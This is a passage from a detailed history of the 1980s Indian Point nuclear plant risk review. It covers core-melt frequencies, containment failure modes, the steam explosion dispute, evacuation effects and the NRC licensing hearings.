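For the briefing, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff listed the main accidents that remained at unit 2:

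| Accident at unit 2 after the repairs | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Loss of coolant, then failure to recirculate the water | 100 |
| Other accidents with containment cooling | About 100 |
| Broken component cooling water pipe | 38 |
| Fire, with leaking pump seals and no containment cooling | 25 |
| Earthquake, with loss of the control room or power and no containment cooling | 25 |
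| Failure to shut down the nuclear reaction | 22 |
| Hurricane, with loss of power | 18 |
| Tornado, with loss of the control room or power and no containment cooling | 16 |
| Earthquake that breaks the containment | 0.7 |
| Burst valves that let reactor water out of the containment | 0.4 |
| Total | About 345 |

The entries add up to about one melt in 2,900 reactor-years. That is a lower frequency than the owners' original estimate of one in 2,100, even though the staff had added accidents that the owners' analysts missed.

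The repairs cut the estimated frequency of core melts at unit 2 to about a third of its earlier value, but the staff estimated that they made severe releases ten times less likely. Severe releases fell further because the repairs dealt with accidents that could disable the containment's cooling as well as the core's. Most of the remaining melt frequency came from accidents that began with a loss of coolant or another internal fault and left the containment's fans and sprays running.

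The remaining figures are somewhat uncertain. The fire estimate, like the one for the broken pipe, included the assumption that uncooled pump seals always fail. The staff also did not count some further improvements the owners had made. Both choices would tend to make the list too pessimistic, but any accident still missing from it would make it too optimistic.

### What the reviewers could not check

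Sandia's review of the Indian Point study was the largest, but its staff and contractors had six months to check two years of work by a much bigger team. The reviewers wrote that a review is incomplete unless it examines the information and analysis behind every part of a risk study. GAO found that, by that standard, nobody had completed a review of the study by 1983. The NRC's fire consultants said they could not check every detail without redoing the analysis. Few engineers had any experience with the newer methods for analyzing earthquakes and fires.

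The 6,000-page study lacked some of the information the reviewers needed. One Sandia analyst found it "difficult to impossible" to evaluate some of the human error estimates, because the documentation was poor and the format hard to follow. The reviewers also complained of unclear or incomplete descriptions of how accidents would unfold.

The reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories also left out at least one potentially important accident, pressurized thermal shock, because they had no time to do the detailed calculations. Years of radiation make a reactor vessel brittle, and a sudden flood of cold water can then crack it while it is still under high pressure. The owners' analysts had not studied this accident, and they had concluded that a ruptured vessel would add little to the risk. Sandia warned that this conclusion might be wrong. The NRC was studying the problem separately and predicted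 that the frequency of such failures at Indian Point would be acceptable.

The reviewers' dependence on the owners' model limited the review more fundamentally. Sandia's team generally assumed that the owners' analysts had described the pipes, valves and instruments correctly. The NRC staff used the same model, with corrections, for their own estimates of how often the core would melt. Rowsome said that they checked every event tree and the more important accidents thoroughly, but did not "second-guess" the owners' modelling of accidents that seemed unimportant.

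This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it could miss accidents to which the owners' analysts had mistakenly given a very low frequency. Those accidents would have looked unimportant, so the reviewers would have been less likely to examine them. The work on the building blocks was meant to catch such errors, and it did so for the broken cooling pipe, but there is no way to know how many others it missed.

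The staff also left out some factors that neither team knew how to calculate. They did not model a whole crew of operators agreeing on the wrong explanation of an accident, as had happened at Three Mile Island, or inventing a way out of one, as at Browns Ferry in 1975. They also did not model design errors that were not apparent from the plant's drawings or equipment records. Rowsome gave the example of a building weaker against earthquakes than its designers intended. Engineers would estimate its strength from the design documents, which would not show the weakness.

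## The dispute over whether the containment would hold, 1980 to 1985

In most of the core melts that Sandia's reviewers added to the two studies, the containment's cooling kept working. Whether those extra melts endangered the public depended on whether the containment building held. Even a completely melted core would harm few people outside the plant if it did, but thousands could die if the building broke early.

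Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff calculated the harm from each kind of containment failure at Indian Point unit 2, and the commission included the results in the slides for its 1984 briefing. The figures assume that the accident has already happened and that people within ten miles evacuate. They are averages over different weather conditions, and the cancer death figures exclude thyroid cancers.

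| What happens to the containment | Early deaths | Later cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| An earthquake destroys it | 2,300 | 7,320 |
| A steam explosion breaks it, or reactor water bypasses it | 1,300 | 3,180 |
| Pressure builds up slowly until it bursts | 0 | 3,770 |
| Burning hydrogen breaks it, with the sprays on | 0.05 | 1,470 |
| Someone or something leaves an opening unclosed | 0 | 311 |
| The core melts through the floor | 0 | 34 |
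| It holds, with some leakage | 0 | 0.5 |

A slow failure causes no early deaths in this table because people have time to leave, but the radioactive material still spreads and exposes many people to smaller doses. For an accident after an earthquake or hurricane, the staff instead assumed that everyone stayed outdoors for 24 hours, in which case a slow overpressure failure would cause 493 early deaths.

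The top row is deliberately pessimistic. The staff expected a strong earthquake to push soil into one side of the containment, perhaps making a large hole. Both the staff and the owners' analysts calculated the release as if there were no containment, so that they would not have to defend a particular hole size.

### The staff's own estimates

The staff began studying the two plants' containments in 1980 to find out what filtered vents and similar equipment could achieve. In November 1981 they published NUREG-0850, a preliminary assessment of core melts at Zion and Indian Point. They then worked on Indian Point for another year, with help from Brookhaven. The staff relied on the owners' model for their melt frequencies, but not for this containment work.

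In their testimony they gave approximate probabilities for what would happen after a core melt:

| Outcome | Sprays working | No containment cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Steam explosion breaks the containment | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Containment not closed off | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hydrogen burn breaks the containment | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Slow overpressure | Not listed | 0.4 |
| Melt-through of the floor | 0.17 | 0.53 |
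| No failure | 0.8 | 0.06 |

Multiplying these probabilities by the harm in the previous table gives an average of about 50 later cancer deaths for a melt with the sprays working, and about 1,500, or about 30 times as many, for a melt in an accident that disables the cooling.

Rasmussen's team had assumed in WASH-1400 that a melted core would always escape from the building eventually. The staff now thought that it would stay inside four times out of five if the sprays worked.

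They used "no failure" to mean that the building would not break open. When the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, asked about the seals where pipes and cables pass through the wall, Frank Rowsome said the calculation allowed for some extra leakage. It used a leak rate of 1 percent of the containment's air per day, ten times the design limit.

Haskin, Darby and Murfin (1982) examined core melts at Zion for the NRC in *Analysis of Hypothetical Severe Core Damage Accidents*, separately from Sandia's review of the owner's study. They estimated the pressure at which the building would burst but lacked the data to say whether the seals would fail sooner.

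### Open valves and connected pipes

A containment has many openings for pipes, air and people, and valves and doors have to close them in an accident. The staff estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that a large opening would stay open, and industry-wide records suggested about the same. Air and steam would escape through such an opening, so the pressure could not build up.

Reactor water can also bypass an intact containment if two closed valves burst and let it into a low-pressure pipe outside. The emergency pumps could not recirculate water that had left the building, so the core would melt with an open path to the air. The staff's containment probabilities exclude this accident because the bypass comes before the melt. Haskin and colleagues examined many possible accidents at Zion and found that those bypassing the containment would do the most harm.

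The staff thought the accident very unlikely at Indian Point. No such valve had ever burst at a nuclear plant. Commissioner James Asselstine asked whether an operator could open both valves by mistake. Rowsome replied that this was practically impossible while the reactor was running, because the valves' power was locked off, an electronic interlock blocked them, and their motors might be too weak to open them against the pressure.

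Harold Denton was less reassuring about other plants. A new risk study of Millstone 3 in Connecticut had attributed 98 percent of the plant's risk to this one accident, and he knew of no plant that had completely solved the problem.

### Hydrogen

When fuel overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam and produces hydrogen, which can burn in the containment and raise the pressure suddenly. Sprays make a burn more likely because they condense steam that would otherwise help keep the hydrogen from igniting. The staff therefore estimated a 3 percent chance of a damaging burn with the sprays on and 1 percent without cooling.

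Rowsome described a hydrogen burn with the sprays on as "fairly benign", because the sprays would already have washed much of the radioactive material out of the air. That description fits early deaths, but the staff's own figure of 1,470 later cancer deaths is large. Hydrogen burns account for more than four-fifths of the average cancer deaths from a melt with working sprays.

Haskin and colleagues were more concerned about cooling that failed and was later restored. With continuous cooling, they expected the Zion containment to survive a burn that started before hydrogen reached 10 percent of the air. Without cooling, steam would prevent burning while hydrogen accumulated. If operators then restored the sprays, the steam would condense and leave enough hydrogen for a burn that could threaten the building. Haskin and colleagues advised operators restoring the sprays to keep the pressure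 low enough for the containment to survive but high enough for the remaining steam to prevent a burn.

### Slow overpressure and the concrete floor

Without cooling, decay heat keeps making steam as long as the molten core is in contact with water. The staff expected the Indian Point containments to fail at 120 to 130 pounds per square inch, eight or nine times atmospheric pressure and a little over twice their design pressure. If water collected under the reactor, the building would reach that pressure about 13 hours after the accident began.

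If the floor stayed dry, the pressure would level off just below the failure point, and the core would melt into the concrete instead. It would take at least three days to melt through, and the ground would then filter the release. Rowsome called this outcome "desirable" compared with the alternative.

This favourable result depended on the kind of concrete in the floor. Most plants used concrete made with limestone, which gives off a lot of gas when molten fuel touches it, adding to the pressure that can burst the building. Indian Point's was made with basalt, which gives off much less. According to Rowsome, no earlier risk study had given a containment without cooling "even a prayer of a chance" of holding in a melted core.

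The predicted pressure stayed so close to the containment's predicted strength that, with a modest error in either, many accidents predicted to end in melt-through could burst the containment instead. By the staff's figures, a burst would be more than 100 times as harmful as a melt-through. Asselstine asked whether the analysis assumed that the fuel would drop out of the vessel as a blob rather than spray out under pressure. Denton promised to cover the point, but the discussion moved to steam explosions and the staff did not return to it.

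Haskin and colleagues estimated the strength of the Zion containment to be higher, at 149 pounds per square inch. They thought a slow buildup of pressure could not burst it in the first six hours of any accident, and that starting a single fan cooler within that time should prevent such a failure.

Fan coolers blow the containment's air over cold pipes and through filters. The staff were not sure the coolers would keep working after a core melt, because particles from the fuel might clog them and the experimental evidence was ambiguous. In their main calculation, the staff assumed the coolers would work. When they repeated it assuming the coolers always failed, most measures of risk rose by a factor of two or three. This increase was modest compared with the other uncertainties, so the staff's conclusions did not depend much on the fan coolers.

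The containment analysis also weakened the case for new equipment, apart from its cost. A filtered vent would help with slow overpressure, but not if an earthquake had already broken the building or if the building would have held anyway. A core catcher would prevent melt-through, which was among the least harmful failures. The staff concluded that the existing containments would perform at least as well as it had once hoped they would with added equipment.

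### How the staff's estimates compared with the owners'

The staff and the owners agreed that cooling the containment mattered most, and that new equipment to reduce the harm from a melt was not worthwhile. But their probabilities were quite different. For the main accidents with working cooling, the owners put the probability of any serious release at one in 10,000, while the staff's figure for hydrogen burns alone was 300 times as high.

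The owners' analysts considered the worst accidents to be those in which an earthquake, fire or storm had disabled the cooling, and they treated a serious release as certain. The staff thought the containment building would burst in only about 40 percent of these accidents, but they were more pessimistic than the owners about the accidents the owners considered safe.

The gap over hydrogen supports the complaint by Argonne's reviewers that the owners' analysts often gave no range for outcomes they considered almost impossible. A range that included the staff's 3 percent would have been very wide. But the staff's slides also gave single values, so they did not show how confident the staff were in them.

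The two sides also differed on how much radioactive material would escape. The owners' analysts had lowered their release estimates with the "source term multiplier", but Denton told the commissioners that his staff had kept to WASH-1400-type estimates and used none of the newer ones.

### Steam explosions

If a large mass of molten fuel drops into the water at the bottom of the reactor vessel, it can break into fragments and boil the water within about a millisecond. The steam may then drive a slug of melt and water up into the vessel's lid. If all the lid's bolts broke at once, it would fly upwards, hit a concrete shield and perhaps pierce the containment dome. This could happen about an hour after the reactor shut down, when many people would still be nearby.

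Everyone accepted that molten fuel could explode in water. Asselstine had recently watched films of Sandia's experiments and remarked that a small amount of material made "a pretty big bang". The disagreement was over whether enough of the core could explode at once.

In WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team had estimated that one core melt in 100 would break the containment in this way, with a range from one in 10 to one in 10,000. A German risk study in 1979 used the same central figure, and in 1982 the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority saw no reason to narrow the range. But a Swedish government committee ruled out such an accident, as did Fauske and Associates, one of the firms that had worked on the Zion and Indian Point studies.

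For NUREG-0850, the NRC staff relied on T. G. Theofanous and M. Saito of Purdue University, who thought a steam explosion was at least 100 times less likely to breach the containment than WASH-1400 had estimated. The staff then used a probability of one in 10,000 in their testimony. By the staff's estimates of harm, steam explosions at that rate would add an average of 0.13 early deaths per core melt, compared with 13 at the WASH-1400 rate.

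Speis (1984), in *Board Notification*, asked the NRC's licensing director to tell the commissioners about a new study by M. Berman, D. V. Swenson and A. J. Wickett of Sandia. The Sandia team had concluded that the probability of containment failure could be anywhere from zero to one. The hearing record had been closed for 16 months, but the commissioners had not yet decided.

### How much fuel can mix with water

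The argument for a low probability was that steam would limit the explosion. Hot fuel pouring into water would make so much steam that the mixture would blow apart before much of the fuel had mixed in. Specialists from the NRC, the laboratories and the industry discussed this at Harpers Ferry, West Virginia, in late 1983, and Speis attached a summary. The industry's representatives put the limit at 10 to 100 kilograms of mixed fuel, while the staff's side put it at 1,000 to 4,000 kilograms.

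A rough calculation shows why the limit matters. According to the summary, most specialists believed that it would take an explosion of more than 2,000 megajoules to break the containment. The Sandia team assumed that each kilogram of melt held 1.2 megajoules of usable heat. Their largest laboratory explosions had turned less than 5 percent of the heat into motion. At 5 percent,

2,000 / (1.2 × 0.05) ≈ 33,000 kilograms,

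which is more than a quarter of the fuel in Zion's core. Even at 15 percent, the highest share that the staff's side thought possible, the explosion would need about 11,000 kilograms. If the staff's limit on mixing is right, the containment is safe from steam explosions.

The Sandia team doubted that anyone could depend on such a limit. Most experiments had used about 20 kilograms of melt or less, but a reactor accident could involve thousands. The models that predicted a limit also relied on simplifying assumptions. Changing one assumption in the Fauske firm's model raised the limit from 100 kilograms to between 550 and 12,000, depending on the size of the fuel fragments.

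### Sandia's sampling method

The Sandia team built a simple model of the whole process, from the pouring fuel to the flying lid. They varied five uncertain inputs:

- the share of the core that had melted, from 0 to 75 percent;
- the width of the stream of melt, from 0 to 3.4 metres, the full width of the core;
- the length of the stream when the explosion began, from 0 to 3 metres;
- the share of heat turned into motion, from 0 to 5 percent;
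- the share of the rising slug that was liquid or solid rather than steam, from 25 to 100 percent.

They divided each range into a low, a middle and a high third. For each set of ranges, a computer drew values at random 10,000 times, treating every value within a range as equally likely. It counted how often the explosion threw the lid fast enough to threaten the containment. They estimated the necessary speed at 50 to 90 metres per second, and the table uses 50.

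| Values sampled | Bottom of the vessel fails | Lid threatens the containment |
|---|---|---|
| Low third of every range | 0 | 0 |
| Middle third of every range | 2,126 | 1 |
| High third of every range | 10,000 | 9,987 |
| Whole of every range | 2,087 | 460 |

These calculations covered only melts near atmospheric pressure, which made up about a quarter of the core melts in the Zion study. Higher pressure might prevent an explosion or make it more powerful, and the team could not say which.

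The middle result of one in 10,000 happens to match the staff's figure, but the team warned against using it as a best estimate because small changes in the setup could alter it greatly. Raising the melt's heat from 1.2 to 1.6 megajoules per kilogram increased the count from 1 to 89. Sampling the stream's area instead of its width could have given a result as high as 1.8 percent. The two descriptions are physically equivalent, but the middle third of the areas covers wider streams than the middle third of the widths.

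### The staff's objection

At the September 1984 briefing, Speis told the commissioners that the staff had seen no reason to change their testimony. He pointed out that the probability approached one only when the Sandia team used the high ranges. Denton added that almost the entire core would have to fall into the water at once. Commissioner Frederick Bernthal thought it more natural for a core to melt slowly and "dribble in". Denton also reported that the manager of the NRC's research programme at Sandia considered one in 10,000 the most likely value.

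The staff had a good point about the high ranges. Failure is nearly certain only if all five inputs are high, which would happen just once in 243 cases if each third of a range were equally likely and the inputs were independent. But the team had found no evidence to justify weighting the ranges this way. When they sampled all five full ranges at once, the lid threatened the containment in nearly 5 percent of trials, which is more than the WASH-1400 estimate. The staff were also wrong to use the middle result as support after the authors had warned against doing so.

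The Sandia result means that the team could not rule out a containment-breaking explosion using experiments on a few kilograms of melt, not that such an explosion was likely. The staff's estimate of one in 10,000 rested on a judgement that mixing would occur at full scale as Theofanous and Saito expected. At Harpers Ferry, the specialists on the staff's side had called such large explosions unlikely but not demonstrably impossible, while the industry's representatives had called them "essentially impossible".

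Asselstine also asked whether a smaller explosion could send a pressure pulse through the reactor system and burst weakened steam generator tubes, which would open a path around the containment. Speis did not give an estimate.

The staff sent the Sandia study to outside experts and planned a meeting for October 1984. The resulting review group reported in 1985. Its members agreed that a steam explosion was unlikely to break the containment but disagreed with the Sandia team's method of establishing the uncertainty. They still recommended more research on steam explosions.

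## The evidence on risk at the Indian Point hearings, 1982 to 1983

The commissioners appointed a licensing board for Indian Point in September 1981, and in April 1982 the board admitted 17 outside parties. The two owners and the NRC staff brought the total to 20. The outside parties included the Union of Concerned Scientists, the New York Public Interest Research Group, Friends of the Earth, the New York City Audubon Society and the Council of the City of New York.

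The hearings opened in June 1982 with emergency planning and stopped in July, when the board needed further guidance from the commissioners. One dispute was over whether a party that described the harm from an accident also had to discuss how likely the accident was. The board had told the parties they could treat the two separately.

The commissioners argued about this on 10 September, in a meeting transcribed as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Affirmation/Discussion and Vote* (1982). John Ahearne said the original order had required both. He already had plenty of information on how disastrous a large release near New York City would be, and he had supported the hearing to learn how probable one was.

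Victor Gilinsky replied that some parties could contribute on consequences but lacked the money or expertise to deal with probability, and that the commissioners could get the probabilities from somebody else. Ahearne said he wanted a discussion rather than a calculation, and that a party could rely on another party's figures. Gilinsky asked whether a witness could just say that an accident was about as likely there as at other plants. Ahearne said that would not be enough, but left the board to decide how much more to ask for. Thomas Roberts, who sided with Ahearne, said "I want linkage." James Asselstine objected that the earlier orders had given the parties no warning of such a rule.

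The majority had a sensible reason for the rule, since the harm from an accident means little without some idea of how often such an accident would happen. But the rule favoured the parties that had their own probabilities. The most detailed probabilities came from the owners' study, and the staff had produced theirs by correcting that study.

A reconstituted board took over that month, with James Gleason as chairman and Frederick Shon and Oscar Paris as the other judges. In November it settled the list of disputed claims about risk, and in January 1983 it resumed the hearings at the county courthouse in White Plains, New York. On 18 February, lawyers for the Union, the environmental groups, the city council and both owners all cross-examined the staff's main risk witness, Frank Rowsome, and his colleague Roger Blond (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1983).

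The record closed on 29 April 1983. The hearings had taken 55 days, and about 221 witnesses had testified, 42 of them for the staff. The transcript ran to more than 15,000 pages, not counting the written testimony.

### The owners' estimates of deaths

The owners' study estimated how often accidents would cause a given number of deaths. GAO summarized the results, including these for unit 2. The best estimates are medians, and the upper bounds are the analysts' 90 percent limits.

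| Accident at unit 2 | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any early death | Once in 17 million reactor-years | Once in 1.7 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | Once in 100 million | Once in 4.8 million |
| Any later cancer death | Once in 3,000 | Once in 1,000 |
| 100 or more later cancer deaths | Once in 5,000 | Once in 1,400 |
| 1,000 or more later cancer deaths | Once in 10,000 | Once in 2,400 |

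Most releases would come slowly enough for people to avoid a fatal dose, but they would expose millions of people to small doses. The owners therefore thought an accident causing cancer deaths was thousands of times more likely than one causing early deaths.

The figure of 17 million depends heavily on using the median rather than the mean. Four of the study's principal investigators testified for the owners on how Indian Point compared with other plants. Bley, Paddleford and colleagues (1983), in *Licensees' Testimony of Dennis C. Bley, Donald F. Paddleford, Thomas E. Potter*, attributed about 95 percent of the early-death risk to one accident, in which two valves burst and reactor water bypasses the containment. They gave its median frequency as once in 25 million reactor-years, while the study's mean frequency was more than ten times as high, at about once in 2.2 million.

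### The staff's estimates

The staff calculated average harm per year instead. Their results for unit 2, after the owners' repairs, were as follows:

| Average per year of operation | Accidents caused by earthquakes and hurricanes | Other accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths, with good medical treatment | 0.014 | 0.0006 | 0.015 |
| Early deaths, without it | 0.034 | 0.0016 | 0.036 |
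| Early injuries | 0.085 | 0.030 | 0.115 |
| Later cancer deaths | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.21 |
| Cost of dealing with contamination | $126,000 | $155,000 | $281,000 |

Averaged over time, including the many years without an accident, the totals come to one early death about every 67 years and one cancer death about every five years.

The main part of the cancer figure is easy to reproduce approximately. The staff's list of accidents after the repairs included three kinds of core melt without containment cooling. Fires would cause 2.5 of these in 100,000 reactor-years, earthquakes another 2.5 and tornadoes 1.6, for a total of 6.6. The staff thought that in 40 percent of such melts the pressure would slowly burst the containment. This would cause about 4,700 cancer deaths, a figure that includes about 960 from thyroid cancer. Multiplying the three numbers gives

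0.000066 × 0.4 × 4,700 ≈ 0.12 cancer deaths a year.

This is somewhat low because it leaves out hurricanes. James Meyer of the staff and Trevor Pratt of Brookhaven gave fuller figures in their testimony, which is in the transcript for 5 April (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1983). They put early melts without containment cooling at 8.3 in 100,000 reactor-years. With that frequency, the result is about 0.16, or three-quarters of the staff's total.

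The staff's main figure for early deaths assumed that people with high radiation doses would get good medical treatment. But the staff attributed 96 percent of those deaths to accidents after earthquakes and hurricanes, which they expected to devastate the whole region. Hospitals would then be least able to help, so the higher figure of 0.036 may be more realistic.

### Where the estimates agreed

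The staff warned that the two sets of risk estimates were not directly comparable because their methods and interpretations of the data differed. Both sides also compared their results with the risks of everyday life. On 14 March 1983 the NRC published preliminary safety goals, under which a plant should add no more than a thousandth to the ordinary risk of accidental death within a mile or of cancer death within 50 miles.

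| Added risk, per million of the ordinary risk | Owners | Staff, after repairs | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death within 1 mile | 14 (unit 2) | About 250 to 330 | 1,000 |
| Cancer death within 50 miles | 7.4 (both units) | 11 (both units) | 1,000 |

The owners and the staff nearly agreed on cancer deaths. The owners estimated that unit 2 would raise the ordinary cancer death rate, 2 per 1,000 people a year, by 0.0006 percent. For the 17.5 million people within 50 miles, that is 0.21 deaths a year, the same as the staff's figure. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, because they had assumed different melt frequencies, containment probabilities and releases.

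The staff's estimate of early deaths was about 20 times the owners'. The owners attributed nearly all the risk to burst valves, while the staff attributed nearly all of it to earthquakes and hurricanes. Much of the difference probably comes from what each side assumed people would do. The owners' analysts had not allowed for an earthquake or storm disrupting an evacuation, and the staff testified that the analysts had therefore probably underestimated the harm. Outside reviewers could not check this because the owners' computer program for calculating harm was proprietary.

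### How much evacuation would help

The staff expected an earthquake or hurricane to put roads, telephones and many houses out of use, so they had assumed that everyone would stay outdoors for the next 24 hours. To see how much this mattered, they calculated the early deaths from each kind of release under three assumptions. The middle column of the table below gives the deaths if nobody evacuates in advance but officials move people off the most contaminated ground about 8 hours after the radioactive cloud passes, or 12 hours for people living more than ten miles away.

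| Damage to the containment at unit 2 | People within ten miles evacuate | No evacuation, but people move within 8 to 12 hours | Everyone stays outdoors for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake destroys it | 2,300 | 3,070 | 8,620 |
| A steam explosion breaks it, or reactor water bypasses it | 1,300 | 1,550 | 3,870 |
| Pressure slowly bursts it | 0 | 15 | 493 |

Rowsome concluded that evacuating in advance achieved little more than moving people off contaminated ground fairly quickly afterwards. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1984 briefing, he said that leaving out evacuation changed the total of 0.015 early deaths a year by only one part in 1,000. This comparison makes evacuation look less useful than it is, because nearly all of the 0.015 comes from earthquakes and hurricanes, for which the staff had already assumed no evacuation. The figures for single accidents are a better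 guide. In the two worst releases, evacuation would prevent between a sixth and a quarter of the early deaths.

This finding weakened one of the Union's original arguments for closing the plants, that nobody could evacuate the surrounding area. But it depended on officials being able to find the contaminated ground and move people off it within hours. Commissioner Frederick Bernthal doubted that this would be as easy with 100,000 people as with ten. Rowsome replied that only people in the path of the cloud would have to move, and only a short distance to one side.

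### A check that used neither risk study

Rowsome gave a rough upper limit on the risk without relying on event trees or containment models. Reactors like those at Indian Point had run for well over 1,000 reactor-years worldwide without a complete core melt. He therefore assumed that one melt would occur every 1,000 reactor-years and that every melt would lead to one of the worst releases. The result was one or two early deaths and five to ten cancer deaths a year.

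He said he would start to think seriously about closing a reactor at ten to 100 deaths a year. He would also start to worry at that level about whether one plant posed more than its share of the risk. Below that level, he thought the question of shares mattered about as much as the fairness of a very small tax.

Rowsome's limit was less secure than it looked, because a record of 1,000 reactor-years without a melt is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of three melts in 1,000 reactor-years. That rate would raise the cancer deaths to between 15 and 30 a year, above his threshold. However, it would take extraordinarily bad luck for every melt to destroy or bypass the containment, so the limit was probably still far too high. His argument reasonably supported the view that the average harm was not enormous. But the commissioners had said that their decision would depend mainly on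 how Indian Point compared with other plants, and Rowsome treated that comparison as unimportant.

### How wide the bounds should be

The owners' analysts had used Bayes' theorem to calculate bounds on the risk. The staff thought these bounds were reasonable for accidents that begin with faults inside the plant, but too narrow overall. They considered it "quite plausible" that the true risk was above or below the owners' range.

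The staff declined to calculate bounds of their own. They said that no mathematical method existed for treating many sources of uncertainty, such as simplified models and omitted accidents, and they did not want to make a subjective estimate. This left the board with an awkward choice between the owners' range, which the staff thought too narrow, and the staff's single numbers, which had no range.

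The staff also argued that their disagreements with the owners about melt frequency were not significant, because properly drawn bounds would have included both sets of estimates. At unit 3, the staff's estimate was above the owners' upper bound. Bounds wide enough to make such differences unimportant would also be too wide to support fine comparisons between Indian Point and other plants.

To test whether the choice of statistical method affected the results, Sandia's reviewers recalculated the bounds for several accidents that begin inside the plant. They used an adaptation of classical statistics, which relies on observed failures and does not start from a prior belief. The results were similar, and the staff concluded that the choice of method was not a large source of error for most of the accident frequencies.

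An invented example shows why that test could not settle the dispute. Suppose an analyst starts with a prior equivalent to half a failure in 500 trials and wants an estimate of the failure rate that is 95 percent certain not to be too low.

| Record | Upper limit, classical method | Upper limit, Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures in 100,000 trials | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| No failures in 1,000 trials | 0.0030 | 0.0013 |

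The two methods agree when the record is long, whatever the analyst believed beforehand, but when it is short, the prior cuts the limit by more than half. Sandia's reviewers had compared accidents with relatively good data, but they still found a few cases where the choice of method mattered because the analysts had no Indian Point records or had not used them.

They did not try to set bounds for earthquakes, fires and storms, which dominated the owners' estimate of melt frequency at unit 2, because the data were too sparse and the methods too new. An NRC consultant testified that the study might have understated the uncertainty for earthquakes and high winds, since neither historical records nor extrapolation from them gives a reliable frequency for the most extreme events. Other reviewers thought the estimated frequencies of releases caused by external events could be wrong by many orders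 of magnitude.

Bley and colleagues answered that the margins below the safety goals were large enough to offset the uncertainty. This argument is persuasive for cancer, because the staff's own estimate was about 90 times below the goal. Rowsome thought it extremely unlikely that errors in the risk assessment could close such a gap. But for early deaths close to the plant, the estimate was only three or four times below the goal, and Rowsome said the staff could not tell with much confidence whether the plant met it.

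Unit 2 did not meet the preliminary goal of no more than one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. By March 1983 the owners' median estimate was 1.4 in 10,000. They also gave a figure of 0.5 in 10,000 that excluded external events, and said that both units met the goal on this basis. They explained that only the Zion and Indian Point studies had covered external events fully. That is a good reason to exclude these events when comparing plants, but melts caused by earthquakes still count towards a plant's total.

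### The intervenors' case

The intervenors told GAO that they could not afford a complete risk study of their own. They planned instead to challenge the method and point out a few specific flaws in the owners' work, so nobody at the hearings presented a full estimate of melt frequency independent of the owners' model.

The intervenors' most general objection was that the analysts' use of judgement was arbitrary, and trustworthy only where the plant itself had plenty of records. One intervenor argued against relying on the study until the data on both reactors had been completely reassessed. The staff conceded that the bounds were subjective but considered judgement a useful way to include uncertainties that statistics would miss. Sandia's comparison partly supports both sides. The choice of method made little difference for well-documented accidents, as the staff said, and the exceptions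 arose where plant records were missing, as the intervenors would have expected.

Both the owners' analysts and the staff had left out sabotage. The intervenors argued that this introduced "substantial uncertainty", because a plant close to New York City might be an unusually visible and attractive target. The staff replied that no risk study had ever included sabotage and that nobody could estimate how likely it was. At the 1984 briefing, Rowsome said that analysts could at least work out what would happen if someone deliberately switched off all the active safety systems. The staff's table of harm gives an idea of how bad the result could be, but without a probability for sabotage, the owners' and staff's totals covered accidents only. None of the parties could show whether including sabotage would have increased those totals much.

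The intervenors also warned about small failures in separate systems that "mysteriously or unexpectedly become linked together", and gave Three Mile Island as an example. The NRC agreed that such interactions were subtle and hard to anticipate. The Power Authority was making a separate study of them at unit 3 and expected to finish it in 1983.

The broken cooling-water pipe supported this concern, since the owners' analysts had overlooked it and Sandia's reviewers had added it. But the analysts had themselves found a similar link in the cable tunnels. Risk studies could clearly find some of these interactions, though nobody knew how many remained.

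One of the intervenors' claims about specific equipment was that the owners had not installed the instruments recommended in an NRC guide for following the course of an accident, a subject the Union had raised in its original petition. Joseph Joyce, a staff engineer, testified that he could not yet say whether the plants followed the guide. The owners' schedule for doing so was not due until 15 April 1983, two weeks before the hearing record closed, and the staff had not completed this review for any plant in the country. He thought the reactors could keep running in the meantime because they met the older instrument requirements.

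Several reviewers criticized the owners because the analysts had not explicitly considered the Ramapo fault, a suspected fault zone near the site, as a source of earthquakes. Sandia's reviewers agreed with the owners that there was too little evidence to treat the fault as active. They concluded that leaving it out had not significantly affected the results.

### Comparing Indian Point with other plants

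The evidence was weakest on the commissioners' main question. At the time, Zion was the only other plant with a comparable study of external events, although analysts had attempted a rough one for Big Rock Point in Michigan. The staff and the owners therefore relied mostly on evidence about accidents that begin inside the plant. For these accidents, the staff concluded that Indian Point's better design fully made up for the larger population around it.

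The estimates for other plants came from studies of very different quality. Bley and colleagues listed the median frequency of the burst-valve accident at several pressurized water reactors:

| Plant | Burst valves let reactor water out of the containment |
|---|---|
| Oconee | Once in 14,000 reactor-years |
| Sequoyah | Once in 200,000 |
| Surry | Once in 250,000 |
| Indian Point 2 and 3 | Once in 25 million |
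| Zion | Once in 33 million |
| Crystal River | Once in 500 million |

The highest figure is about 35,000 times the lowest. The owners' witnesses attributed the range to differences in design, testing and maintenance. Those differences are real, and the staff agreed that Indian Point was less exposed to this accident than most plants. But the witnesses acknowledged that the studies they were comparing also differed in data, scope and sometimes method. The table does not show how much of the gap between Indian Point and Oconee comes from the plants and how much from the analysts' choices.

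Rowsome later told the commissioners that the evidence on this question was less clear than on the others. He was confident that the risk to any one person living near Indian Point was well within the range at other plants, because that risk does not depend on how many other people live nearby. He could not say the same about the total risk to the public, which depends on population.

### The auditors' verdict

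GAO sent its report to Congress on 24 May 1983, less than four weeks after the record closed. The auditors relied on interviews and the outside reviews, and did not test the owners' study themselves. They concluded that the analysts had identified the main contributors to risk at Indian Point, but not the precise level of risk.

GAO thought it would therefore be "extremely difficult" to compare Indian Point with other plants, whose studies had the same problem. Its auditors gave the example of two unnamed plants with the same estimated melt frequency, one melt in 2,500 reactor-years. The NRC staff considered such estimates uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction, so one plant might really have a melt every 250 reactor-years and the other every 25,000.

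## The licensing board's recommendations and the Commission's decision, 1983 to 1985

The parties filed their proposed findings in July 1983, and on 24 October the three judges of the licensing board sent their recommendations to the commissioners. All three thought both reactors could keep running with reasonable assurance of public safety. They disagreed about how much weight the commissioners should give to accidents that were very unlikely but would kill a great many people.

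### What the judges agreed on
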